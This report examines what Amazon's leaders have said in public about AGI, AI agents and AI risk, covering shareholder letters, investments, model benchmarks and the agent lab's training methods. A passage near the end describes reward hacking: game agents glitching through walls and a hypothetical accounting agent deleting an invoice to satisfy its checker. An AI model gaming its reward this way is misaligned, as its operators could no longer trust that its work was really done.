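# What Amazon's leaders have said in public about AGI, AI agents and AI risk

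## Who speaks for Amazon on AI, and in what kinds of source

Amazon is an American technology company that makes most of its operating profit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet. It develops AI models, sells other companies' models to its cloud customers, and owns large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers. Its executives talk about AI in letters to shareholders, messages to staff, earnings calls, press interviews and conference speeches. Commentators often remark that these executives have said little about AI's gravest dangers. Whether that is true depends on which people and sources one counts, because the people who have spoken for Amazon on AI held quite different jobs, and some have since left.

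### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do. Speakers define it differently, so a prediction about AGI means little without the speaker's definition. At Amazon, "AGI" has also been the name of a department. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025), the Artificial General Intelligence team oversaw Nova, Amazon's family of AI models, and the "digital brains" of the Alexa voice assistant. An executive with "AGI" in their job title may well be discussing a product such as Alexa.

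An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, rather than only answering questions. An agent asked to book a flight would open the airline's website, fill in the form and pay. In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, Luan and Abbeel announced a lab for building agents and described the aim as "practical AI that can actually do things for us".

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It can fall behind within months if competitors release better ones.

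Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It does not include job losses, biased decisions or bad investments, so an executive can discuss AI and employment at length without addressing it.

### Developer, supplier and investor

Amazon develops AI models, so its executives have a product to promote. Luan and Abbeel called agents "the next playing field" when they were hiring people to build them. They may have been right, but their jobs also gave them a reason to think so. As a developer, Amazon also faces the question of what its own systems might do in the wrong hands, which a company that was only a supplier could leave to its customers.

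The supplier role brings in far more money. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39% on the year before, and AWS accounted for $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income. Three months earlier, Amazon had said the AI part of AWS was bringing in more than $25 billion a year. Much of this business comes from companies whose models compete with Amazon's. Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that OpenAI has committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, from 2027, and that Anthropic will take up to five gigawatts. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

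Amazon sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and others through a service called Bedrock, so it does best when many good models exist and customers want several of them. On the October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist side by side within two or three years and that most companies would use more than one, as reported in Chinese by 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That forecast is reasonable, and it is also the one that most favors Bedrock. Amazon would benefit less if one developer reached AGI well ahead of the rest. Jassy has a second reason to sound confident about demand, because shareholders want to know why Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and why its free cash flow was negative by $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September.

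Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026. EconoTimes breaks this down into $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Another $15 billion remained available under a financing agreement. The $33 billion reported in some news coverage is therefore the most Amazon has committed, and it has paid a little over half of that.

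The stake is worth many times its cost. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, reported a Reuters calculation that valued it at $271.8 billion at a share price of $78, or about 9% of Amazon's own market value. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At that price, the holding would be worth roughly $388 billion. Most of this value is on paper. Existing holders generally face limits on selling for up to 180 days, and some for up to a year. Amazon will also receive many of its shares only later, because its notes bar it from holding more than 12% of Anthropic. The shares carry no votes, so Amazon cannot use them to control what Anthropic does or says.

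Amazon has put more cash into OpenAI, $50 billion for about 5% of the company. It invested $15 billion in February 2026 and promised $35 billion more on conditions that included a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough. Neither had happened by the end of July, but Amazon still paid in full, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

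These holdings already affect Amazon's accounts. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) point out in *Amazon postQ* that the company's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from investments. It is harder to say how the holdings would affect what Amazon's executives say about AI risk. An executive who raised alarm about frontier AI could reduce the value of both stakes, while one who dismissed the dangers would contradict Anthropic, whose leaders warn about them in public. Saying little avoids both problems, but having a motive to say little doesn't show that executives have done so, and an executive with a financial interest in a view may hold it sincerely.

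### The speakers and their posts

| Speaker | Post | Dates in post |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy | President and chief executive of Amazon | Since July 2021 |
| Jeff Bezos | Founder and executive chair | Executive chair since July 2021 |
| Matt Garman | Chief executive of AWS | Since June 2024 |
| Rohit Prasad | Senior vice-president and head scientist for AGI | 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| David Luan | Head of the AGI lab in San Francisco | Late 2024 to February 2026 |
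| Peter DeSantis | Head of the division for AI models, chips and quantum computing | Since December 2025 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Head of frontier model research, under DeSantis | Since December 2025 |

Prasad moved to AGI from Alexa, where he had worked since 2013. Amazon set up his AGI team after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025) calls this a scramble to develop a competitive language model. Former Alexa executives held nearly all the senior jobs on the team. Luan came from outside Amazon, having worked at OpenAI and co-founded Adept, which built agents. Amazon initially staffed the San Francisco lab with people it had hired from Adept.

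In a message to staff on 17 December 2025, which Amazon also published, Jassy put the AGI team, the chip designers and the quantum computing researchers into one organisation under DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. He said he did this because of the advantage of improving models, chips and cloud software together. He also announced that Prasad was leaving and put Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined Amazon in 2024, in charge of the team that builds the base models. Jassy mentioned "the team we've called 'AGI'" but did not explain what AGI is or when it might arrive.

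DeSantis is an infrastructure engineer. In 27 years at Amazon, he had run EC2, the service that rents out computers by the hour, from its launch in 2006, and later took charge of the company's data centres. As his background would suggest, in his public remarks in 2026 he talked more readily about cost and chips than about the nature of intelligence.

Luan left in February 2026, and in July Amazon closed the separate San Francisco lab and cut jobs in the AGI division, according to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*, a Hungarian news report. Luan and Prasad, the two people with the most reason to discuss AGI in public on Amazon's behalf, had both left by the spring of 2026. Prasad now runs the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to Boston University's *Rohit Prasad*.

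### How good Amazon's own models are

In June 2026 DeSantis told the broadcaster CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" on the biggest and most demanding workloads. He hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". Both quotations appear in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The article's summary shortens the first to "haven't been at the frontier", although DeSantis limited the admission to the most demanding work. It also describes his hope as closing the gap within a year, which is a much more ambitious goal than being "in the conversation".

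Amazon introduced its next important model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, the yearly AWS conference in Las Vegas. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and is designed for software engineering and agents. It is Amazon's first home-built open-weight model (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Open-weight means that customers can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Mzekandaba's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (2026) reports that customers had told AWS they wanted such a model from an American provider. The strongest open-weight rival in Amazon's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI.

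*Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports results that allow a rough check on DeSantis's hope. The company considers its most objective measure to be a private set of software tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of these at the first attempt, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.6%) and OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.5 (55.3%), but less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%). On a harder private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5%, compared with 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo compared much better on one public coding test, DeepSWE, where it scored 74.2%, slightly above both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

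Amazon describes Ergo as "in the mix with the frontier". That seems generous given its results on the long tasks, which are the closest in the comparison to the demanding workloads DeSantis had mentioned. Ergo leads the American open-weight models on coding but trails the best closed models by a wide margin on most tests, with half of DeSantis's year still to run. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon put more emphasis on speed and price. It put the average cost of a task from the private software set at $1.41, about a tenth less than with Kimi, and at the same conference it presented Trainium3SR, a chip system for running trained models quickly. On X, Bezos urged companies to "build it into your commercial products".

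### What each kind of source can show

Jassy plans his yearly letter to shareholders and his messages to staff. He chooses the subjects and has time to weigh the wording, knowing that reporters will read the result. These documents are the best evidence of what Amazon wants on the record, but rather poor evidence of what its leaders worry about, since in a letter to investors Jassy is mainly justifying how the company spends their money. In his December 2025 message, for example, he credited Prasad with "twelve state-of-the-art foundation models", but six months later DeSantis told CNBC that the models had not been at the frontier. The two statements can be reconciled, because Jassy was praising value for money as well as capability. But he was also writing a farewell, where compliments are expected, while DeSantis was speaking to a reporter, who can ask how the models compare with OpenAI's.

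Executives make admissions of that sort in interviews, but mostly on subjects the interviewer raises. Business reporters ask about market share and chips, and an executive who isn't asked about catastrophic risk has little reason to bring it up. Earnings calls are narrower still, since analysts ask about growth and spending. Editing also affects what the public sees of an interview, as the trimmed version of DeSantis's remark shows.

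A spokesperson's statement gives the company's position, usually briefly and with little reasoning. When Amazon closed the San Francisco lab, it said it was focusing on the work most valuable to customers and would keep developing large models. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, interpreted the cuts as a retreat. The statement shows what Amazon was willing to say about the closure, but not whether Wilkins was right.

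Anonymous reports of private conversations are weaker evidence than filings and on-the-record statements. The Financial Times account of the OpenAI investment relies on both kinds of evidence. Amazon disclosed the $50 billion in a financial filing, but the claim that it agreed to pay the whole sum only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft comes from unnamed people. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its stake. Readers cannot tell whether unnamed sources were present at the conversations they describe or what they stood to gain. Their reports are still worth including, if labeled as anonymous, because executives sometimes voice doubts only in private.

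A speaker's role at the time also matters. Luan was speaking as head of an Amazon lab in 2025, but not after February 2026. Bezos chairs the board but does not run the company, so his posts on X are harder to treat as policy than statements from Jassy or Garman.

For the same reasons, a topic's absence from one kind of source proves little about the others. Even if Jassy's shareholder letters never mentioned catastrophic risk, Amazon could have published a safety policy on it, and Prasad or DeSantis could have answered a question about it on stage. Showing that Amazon's leaders have been silent on a topic requires checking all of these sources.

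## What Andy Jassy's letters and memos say about AI

Jassy has set out his views on AI most fully in his annual April letter to Amazon's shareholders. He gave AI one paragraph near the end of the letter for 2022. In the letter for 2025, AI was his main reason for planning to spend about $200 billion in a single year.

### The letters for 2022, 2023 and 2024

Amazon published the 2022 letter in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Jassy discussed AI last, after groceries, health care and satellites. He expected large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to "transform and improve virtually every customer experience". He argued that companies had adopted older kinds of machine learning slowly until computing power became cheap. He thought the new models would spread faster because of their "radically general and broad recall and learning capabilities", which is the closest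 he comes to the idea of AGI in any of the four letters. Most of his figures were about chips. For example, he said that Amazon's Trainium ran common models up to 140% faster than graphics chips at up to 70% lower cost. He wrote that he could have filled a whole letter with AI but would leave that for another year.

In his letter for 2023, which Amazon published in April 2024, Jassy divided generative AI into three layers. These were the chips and software for building models, services such as Bedrock that give customers access to finished models, and the applications people use. Amazon was investing in all three, but he expected other companies to build most of the applications, many of them on AWS. His evidence was mainly customer stories, such as that of the bank NatWest, which had cut the time it needed to get value from an AI project from 12–18 months to under seven months. Jassy thought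 that generative AI might be the biggest technological change since the internet, and that its benefits to society and business would "astound us all". He did not discuss possible harms to society.

In that letter, Jassy also quoted a principle with some bearing on safety, from a 2003 planning document for AWS. The document said AWS would not load its basic services with constraints to stop developers from hurting themselves, and would instead "optimize for developer freedom and innovation." It was about storage and computing, and about harm to developers themselves rather than to other people. But Jassy presented generative AI as the next set of such services, and he didn't ask whether the principle suited it equally well. He did mention Guardrails, a Bedrock feature that lets customers limit the questions their applications will answer.

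Jassy wrote much of the 2024 letter, which Amazon published in April 2025, as answers to questions beginning with "why". One was whether AI would have as much impact as some people claimed, and how soon. He replied that it would change nearly every customer experience, that this would take more than a year or two but less than ten years, and that companies that failed to plan for it would not be competitive. Another was why Amazon should invest "this much this quickly". He answered that AWS has to buy data centres and chips many months before it can charge customers for them, so when demand surges, its spending rises before its revenue does. He said AI revenue was running at a "multi-billion-dollar" yearly rate and growing by more than 100% a year, but he did not say how much Amazon planned to spend.

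### The 2025 letter: six "truths" about AI

Jassy was much more specific in the letter Amazon published a year later, on 9 April 2026. He addressed the public debate about whether AI was over-hyped, whether it was a bubble, and whether it would earn attractive margins and returns on invested capital. His answers, "at least for Amazon", were "no, no, and yes". He supported them with six points he called "truths that are hard to debate".

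| Jassy's point | Main figures he gave |
|---|---|
| People have adopted AI faster than any earlier technology | ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and now has over 900 million a week |
| Companies are choosing AWS for AI | AI revenue at AWS was running at over $15 billion a year in early 2026 |
| AWS could be growing even faster | It added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and still could not meet demand |
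| Amazon's chip business will be larger than most people think | Chip revenue was running at over $20 billion a year |
| Fast growth means heavy spending first | AWS pays for equipment 6–24 months before it bills customers |
| Customer commitments make the returns predictable | OpenAI alone had committed over $100 billion |

Some of these statements are facts and others are forecasts, so "hard to debate" is generous. Jassy compared the $15 billion with the $58 million a year that AWS was taking three years after its own launch, and calculated that the AI business was nearly 260 times larger. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is flattering because AWS began with hardly any customers, while its AI services went on sale to an enormous existing customer base. It is more useful to compare the $15 billion with AWS's total revenue, then running at $142 billion a year, of which AI made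 up about a tenth.

The OpenAI commitment is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because Amazon had just become a large investor in OpenAI. Jassy mentioned other customer agreements but did not name the customers or give amounts.

His points on chips and on cash are in some tension. He expected chips and servers to stay useful for five or six years, long enough to earn back their cost. He also said that Trainium3 gave customers 30–40% more performance for their money than Trainium2, and that customers were already reserving Trainium4 about 18 months before its wide release. If each generation improves that much, older chips may lose value well before their fifth year. Jassy would presumably reply that customers will rent old chips as long as computing power is scarce, which it was in April 2026. The returns he promised therefore depend a good deal on the scarcity lasting.

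Jassy's forecasts have held up well so far. AWS's growth rate rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 39% in the third quarter of 2026. In April he thought it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell its chips to other companies for use outside AWS. By October he planned to start by the end of 2027, 鲍 reports.

### Capital spending in 2026

Most of Jassy's case for AI in the 2025 letter is an argument for Amazon's capital spending (capex), the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. "We're not investing approximately $200 billion in capex in 2026 on a hunch," he wrote. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire called that line "basically the thesis statement" of the letter, which it described as a defence of Amazon's biggest bets.

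Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company announced that it planned to spend $200 billion, and in July Jassy raised that to $220 billion, which also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In October he kept to that figure but expected to spend "significantly" more in 2027, 鲍 reports. Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was $11 billion in 2025 but turned negative in 2026.

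Jassy's justification in October was that he expected AWS sales to rise by 40% in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. The two ends of that range require very different growth rates. AWS revenue was running at $184 billion a year, and two years of 40% growth would take it to about $360 billion. To reach $1 trillion in five years, AWS would then have to keep growing at about 40% a year for three more years. To reach it in ten, AWS would need to grow about 14% a year over the remaining eight.

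Amazon's shares rose more than 5% on the day of the April letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026). The shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when the company reported its October results, partly because it was using up cash and partly, D'Innocenzio writes, because investors were worried about its core business.

### What the letters leave out

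In the 2025 letter, Jassy responds to the claim that AI is "over-hyped" by citing users, revenue, chip orders and contracts. He treats it as a question about money, not about what AI can do or how it might affect society. His boldest claim about society is that AI may have an impact comparable to that of electricity, which "would eventually reorganize every factory, home, and industry on Earth", and that AI's impact might come ten times faster. He offers this as a reason to invest early and does not consider whether a change of that size and speed could also be dangerous.

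A search of all four letters gives the same result. The counts below cover only Jassy's text, not the 1997 Bezos letter that Amazon reprints after it each year.

| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| general intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| safety | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| responsible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| risk (including "risks" and "risk-taking") | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

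None of the five matches concerns dangers from AI. The one use of "safety", in the 2023 letter, is about robots in warehouses. In the 2024 letter, "responsible" describes leaders, who must find the best answer for customers. Jassy uses "risk" three times in that letter, to praise the risk-taking behind Amazon's early products, to warn that the company would "risk undermining" its future if its people stopped learning, and to urge staff to take risks. He uses "responsibly" once in the 2025 letter, where he advises companies to invest as aggressively as they responsibly can. Bezos's 1997 letter uses "risk" three more times, all about competition and expansion.

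Jassy's letters and memos don't discuss the dangers of AI in other terms either. The closest he comes is in his remarks about Guardrails and security. By security he means protecting customers' data and models from outsiders, not preventing the models from harming people.

Jassy's omission of weapons and loss of control may not reveal much about his beliefs, since warning about them would not help him justify his spending to investors. Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026) points out that he also wrote little or nothing in the 2025 letter about the independent sellers who account for most of the products sold on Amazon's site. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an analyst quoted there, called that omission "striking", but it does not show that Jassy thinks sellers are unimportant. Jassy also warned officials about AI in June 2026, two months after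 the letter came out, which suggests that the letter did not include all his views.

Jassy found room in the 2025 letter for a New Zealand rock band and a joke from a hockey game he went to as a boy, but not for catastrophic risk. This suggests he did not think shareholders needed to hear about it from him, but it is weak evidence that he thinks the risk is small.

### The June 2025 memo on agents and jobs

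On 17 June 2025 Jassy sent his staff a long message about generative AI, which Amazon published the same day. He had less need to justify spending to them, but none of the six search terms appears in the message either. However, he wanted employees to use AI more, which gave him another reason to leave out warnings.

The memo contains his fullest account of agents. He defined them broadly, as software that uses AI to carry out tasks for people or other systems, and his examples ranged from writing code and doing research to shopping and planning travel. He predicted "billions of these agents, across every company and in every imaginable field", and said they were "coming fast". He gave no date and did not explain where the number came from. His definition also makes the number easy to reach, because it covers programs that only summarise web pages or translate text, and a company can copy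 such programs as often as it likes. A prediction that agents would do a particular job without supervision by a given year would have been easier to check.

Jassy described agents as "teammates" that would take over routine work and leave people more time for strategy and invention. He did not say what happens when an agent makes a serious mistake or who should check its work.

Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some roles and more in others, and that it was hard to know how this would balance out. But "in the next few years" he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce", meaning office staff rather than warehouse workers. He advised employees to learn about AI, attend workshops and experiment, and said those who embraced the change would be "well-positioned".

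The jobs forecast drew most of the attention. CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce* made it sound more imminent than Jassy had, and described agents as "AI robots", though he was writing about software. In Fortune, Del Rey (2025) described the memo as part of Jassy's longer effort to cut costs at a company that Bezos had left "bloated and sometimes wasteful". On that reading, AI gave Jassy a new way to make cuts he already wanted to make.

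Jassy softened his tone at the end of July but did not withdraw his forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that he said companies could either embrace AI or "wish it away and have it shape you". He also said that coding agents let Amazon's developers start from a more advanced point.

In October 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, and many people assumed the forecast was coming true. Jassy denied it on an earnings call that week. He said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and not really about money either. "It's culture", he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). Years of fast growth, he explained, had left Amazon with more people and more layers of management. Gizmodo questioned why a company whose quarterly sales had just risen 13% to $180.2 billion would cut so many jobs. Strong sales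 fit Jassy's statement that money was not the main reason, but they don't show whether AI was.

His explanation has some independent support. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) noted that technology companies had hired too many people after the pandemic, and ranked AI below other causes of the weak job market. Amazon had also cut 27,000 corporate jobs by the time of the 2022 letter, when generative AI was too new to have replaced many people. The words "not right now" are consistent with the June forecast, so the October cuts neither confirm nor refute it.

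The best evidence in Jassy's own writing for his forecast of a smaller corporate workforce comes from the 2025 letter. He reported that six engineers using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had rebuilt the software that runs models on Bedrock in 76 days. He thought the job would normally have taken 40 people about a year, which implies a saving of roughly 97% in working time. But this is one project, chosen by the chief executive, the engineers were "very skilled", and the normal working time is an estimate rather than a measurement. Even a much smaller saving would matter if it held across the company. Jassy presented the story to shareholders as a lesson in being willing to start again, and he did not repeat his forecast. Where he brought up employment, in a passage on warehouse robots, he called Amazon "one of the largest job creators in the country".

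## How Rohit Prasad and David Luan defined AGI and the path to it

Jassy's letters never mention AGI, but Prasad and Luan had the term in their job titles, so interviewers asked them what it meant. By late 2025 they gave similar answers, both describing an AI that could do the work people do on a computer. Luan said it would come soon, while Prasad thought the date didn't matter.

### Prasad's definition

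Prasad defined AGI in a September 2023 interview with the news site Semafor, soon after Amazon put him in charge of its AGI team. In Albergotti's *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?* (2023), he described it as AI that is "capable of any tasks that you want it to do" and can learn "with minimal human input". He called large language models a "waypoint" towards AGI and said they lacked lasting memory, could not calculate without a tool, and could reason only over short stretches.

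Taken literally, this is a very high bar, since failing at a single task would rule an AI out. But Prasad used the same word for a product line as for this distant scientific goal. He called Alexa "one of the biggest manifestations of that AGI", and even a "super intelligence that works on your behalf". The new Alexa he was promoting had still not gone on sale 15 months later.

A year later, TIME's profile of Prasad (2024) described AGI as his "north star". The magazine used the term to mean AI that is as smart as a human. Prasad told TIME by email that "the journey that drives us" mattered, not the number of years it would take.

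In 2025 he narrowed his definition. Madrona's *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, a venture capital firm's account of an interview with him, quotes him as saying that a milestone for AI was to do "everything you and I can do at expert level through a computer". He repeated this in December 2025 to theCUBE (2025), a technology video channel, and added that the AI should reach expert level in many fields. Physical work would come later, through robotics. The new definition is easier to meet than the 2023 one because it leaves out physical work, though "expert level" is a stricter standard than being capable.

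Prasad was optimistic about reaching AGI. In December 2024 an interviewer asked him whether progress in language models had slowed. "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension," he replied, according to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s top AI exec says industry concerns that LLMs have ‘hit a wall’*. He thought such shifts sometimes came every three years and sometimes every ten. That is a reason to expect progress eventually, but a ten-year wait would upset most predictions about AGI. A year later he was slightly more cautious. When theCUBE asked him about diminishing returns, he said "maybe" there would be a wall, but that researchers had always found a way round earlier ones. He still listed memory as an unsolved problem, along with building models that improve themselves with little help from users.

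### Whether Prasad's AGI could be tested

Prasad told theCUBE that AGI as he defined it was "not very measurable and that's okay in my mind". He preferred to ask whether AI made people's lives better or companies more profitable. His "success criteria" for AGI was "how easy it is for everyone to build their dreams". His example was a 16-year-old making an application with Nova Forge, the Amazon service for customising Nova models that he was there to promote. These are reasonable goals for a product, but they don't distinguish AGI from other useful software such as spreadsheets, which have also made many companies more profitable.

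His definition is more testable than he acknowledged. A tester could give an AI and human experts the same tasks that professionals in many fields do on computers, then ask judges to compare the results without knowing which were the AI's. Someone would have to decide how many fields to include and how many failures to tolerate, as with any professional exam.

He was just as dismissive of existing tests. "None of these benchmarks are real," he told the technology journalist Heath (2025), in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*. He argued that real benchmarking would require all developers to use the same training data and to keep the test questions entirely out of it. The second condition is sensible, because a model that has seen the questions may remember the answers. The first is odd, because it would show which company has the best training methods, whereas a customer wants to know which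 finished model works best, whatever data went into it. Competing companies would also never agree to train on the same data.

Heath pointed out that the complaint was convenient for Amazon, whose previous Nova model then ranked 79th on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That same week, Amazon's AGI lab was still using benchmarks to advertise Nova Act, its product for building browser agents, which it said had beaten other models on WorkArena L1 and REAL Bench. A year later, Amazon tested Ergo on private software tasks, which met Prasad's second condition, and Ergo still finished well behind the best closed models. Leaked test questions therefore can't be the whole reason that Amazon's models have ranked low.

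### Luan's definition

Luan gave a two-part definition of AGI in February 2025 on *Unsupervised Learning*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint (*David Luan*, 2025). The first part was a model that can do "anything useful that a human does on a computer". The second was a model that can learn to do such a thing as fast as a human generalist can. He thought either was "really not that far away".

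Luan put it differently in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. He told Heath that OpenAI's old definition, a system that outperforms humans at economically valuable tasks, had been "an interesting, almost doomer North Star". He said he would rather build "a universal teammate for every knowledge worker", and he defined AGI as a model able to "help a human do anything they want to do on a computer". He called this the first milestone that would lead him to say "we're basically there".

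Unlike in February, the model now only has to help a person do things, which is a weaker requirement than doing them, and the definition no longer mentions learning speed. The learning-speed requirement was the more useful part for testing, because one could give a model and a capable person the same unfamiliar software and time them both. It also resembles Prasad's 2023 condition that AGI should learn with little human input, which he too had left out of his definition by 2025.

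Prasad and Luan agreed that benchmarks had become unreliable. Luan compared them to "the megapixel wars" among early digital cameras, when makers advertised a number that had little to do with photo quality. Prasad was content for AGI to go unmeasured, but Luan told Unsupervised Learning that measurement deserved far more prestige and attention than much of the other work in the field.

Luan also expected AGI to change society slowly. He cited Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck. People would be the bottleneck here, because they would have to redesign their work around the new models and decide whether to accept them.

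### Why Luan wanted agents to practise

Luan's plan for reaching AGI started from a weakness in how language models learn. They train mostly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. A model does well by matching what people wrote, and Luan told Heath that it "never learns why the next word is the right answer". In February, he argued that this training even discourages discovery, because a new idea is by definition missing from the text the model has to match.

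Copying works well enough for conversation, but an agent will eventually reach a screen unlike anything in its training data. With nothing to copy, it may act unpredictably. To act sensibly there, it needs to know what its actions will do, for example that pressing a certain button will delete a customer's records. Luan thought agents had to learn this by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for actions that reach a goal. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, he said nobody would train a tennis player by having them spend 99% of their time watching videos of tennis.

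His main precedent was the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had its program play many simulated games against itself and rewarded winning strategies, until the program found moves that no human had played. But a system that started with no knowledge would take far too long to learn by trial and error, since it would have to rediscover human language before it could learn to file a tax return. Luan therefore wanted to start with a language model and then train it by trial and error. He and Abbeel had named this combination as a focus of their lab when they founded it.

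The lab built simulated copies of workplace software, which it called gyms, for the model to practice in. Luan's examples were versions of sales databases, accounting programs, medical records and design tools. In a gym, the model sets itself a goal, tries to reach it, and receives a reward if it succeeds. Luan called this "self-play", but it only loosely resembles self-play in Go because office software has no opponent. He thought Amazon had an advantage because its teams do almost every kind of office work, from buying inventory to running medical clinics, and could supply realistic tasks.

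The reward has to depend on what the agent really did, and Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, published in January 2026, explains how the lab checks this. Each task specifies the required end state, the changes the agent may make along the way, and the changes it must never make. If the task is to send an email, the agent gets its reward only if the database contains exactly one new email and no unrelated record has changed, so clicking "send" is not enough. The agent must pass such checks thousands of times while the gym varies the page layout and loading speed. By the time the article was published, the lab had gyms for dozens of kinds of software and thousands of tasks.

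Luan's claim that copying never teaches a model why things happen seems too strong. Models learn from text that includes manuals, bug reports and complaints about deleted files, which describe the effects of actions. If models learned nothing from these, they would be a poor starting point for practice. His plan depends only on the weaker claim that reading isn't enough to make an agent reliable, which is much easier to accept.

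Work with no clear right answer, such as a legal opinion, is a harder problem. Luan's solution was to have a model judge the result, because models are better at recognising good work than at producing it. An agent trained this way may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the job well. Luan told Unsupervised Learning about game-playing agents at OpenAI that finished levels by glitching through walls. He offered this as proof that trial and error produces original ideas. It is, but the agents also earned their reward in a way the games' designers never intended. An accounting agent that exploited flaws in the same way might balance the books by deleting an invoice. The check on unrelated records would catch that, but it wouldn't work for a legal opinion because there is no database to check.

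Agents must also cope with things that the simulation left out. In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), a researcher at the Amazon lab, gave the example of an agent that can submit an expense claim in a test environment but goes wrong when a real login session expires.

### How reliable Nova Act was

In spring 2025 Luan said in VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* that people would probably never go back to an agent that wiped their database "one out of ten times" when they wanted a single record updated. Even small error rates matter because they add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. Luan mentioned customers with a 93-step testing routine, which the 99% agent would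 finish only about 39% of the time. Real agents can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, which the gyms train them to do.

Amazon and Luan gave three main reliability figures for Nova Act in 2025.

| Date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over 90% | Amazon's internal tests of single actions that often defeat agents, such as choosing a date |
| August 2025 | 95% or more | Results at several business customers, according to Luan |
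| December 2025 | 90% | Browser workflows built by early customers |

The first and last figures are similar, but the first measures single actions and the last measures whole workflows. An agent that got 90% of single actions right would complete a 20-step task only about 12% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right. So the December figure could represent a large improvement, depending on how long the workflows were. Neither the press release from Amazon (2025) nor the lab's announcement, *Building AI agents that actually work*, gives the length or number of the workflows. Luan's August figure was higher, perhaps because he was talking about fewer customers. His target was 99%.

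The customers had also designed these workflows themselves. When Amazon released the preview in March, it advised developers to break a job into small commands, because agents given only a broad goal still needed "constant human hovering and supervision". A 90% success rate on workflows built this way is weak evidence of how an agent would handle an unfamiliar job described in one sentence.

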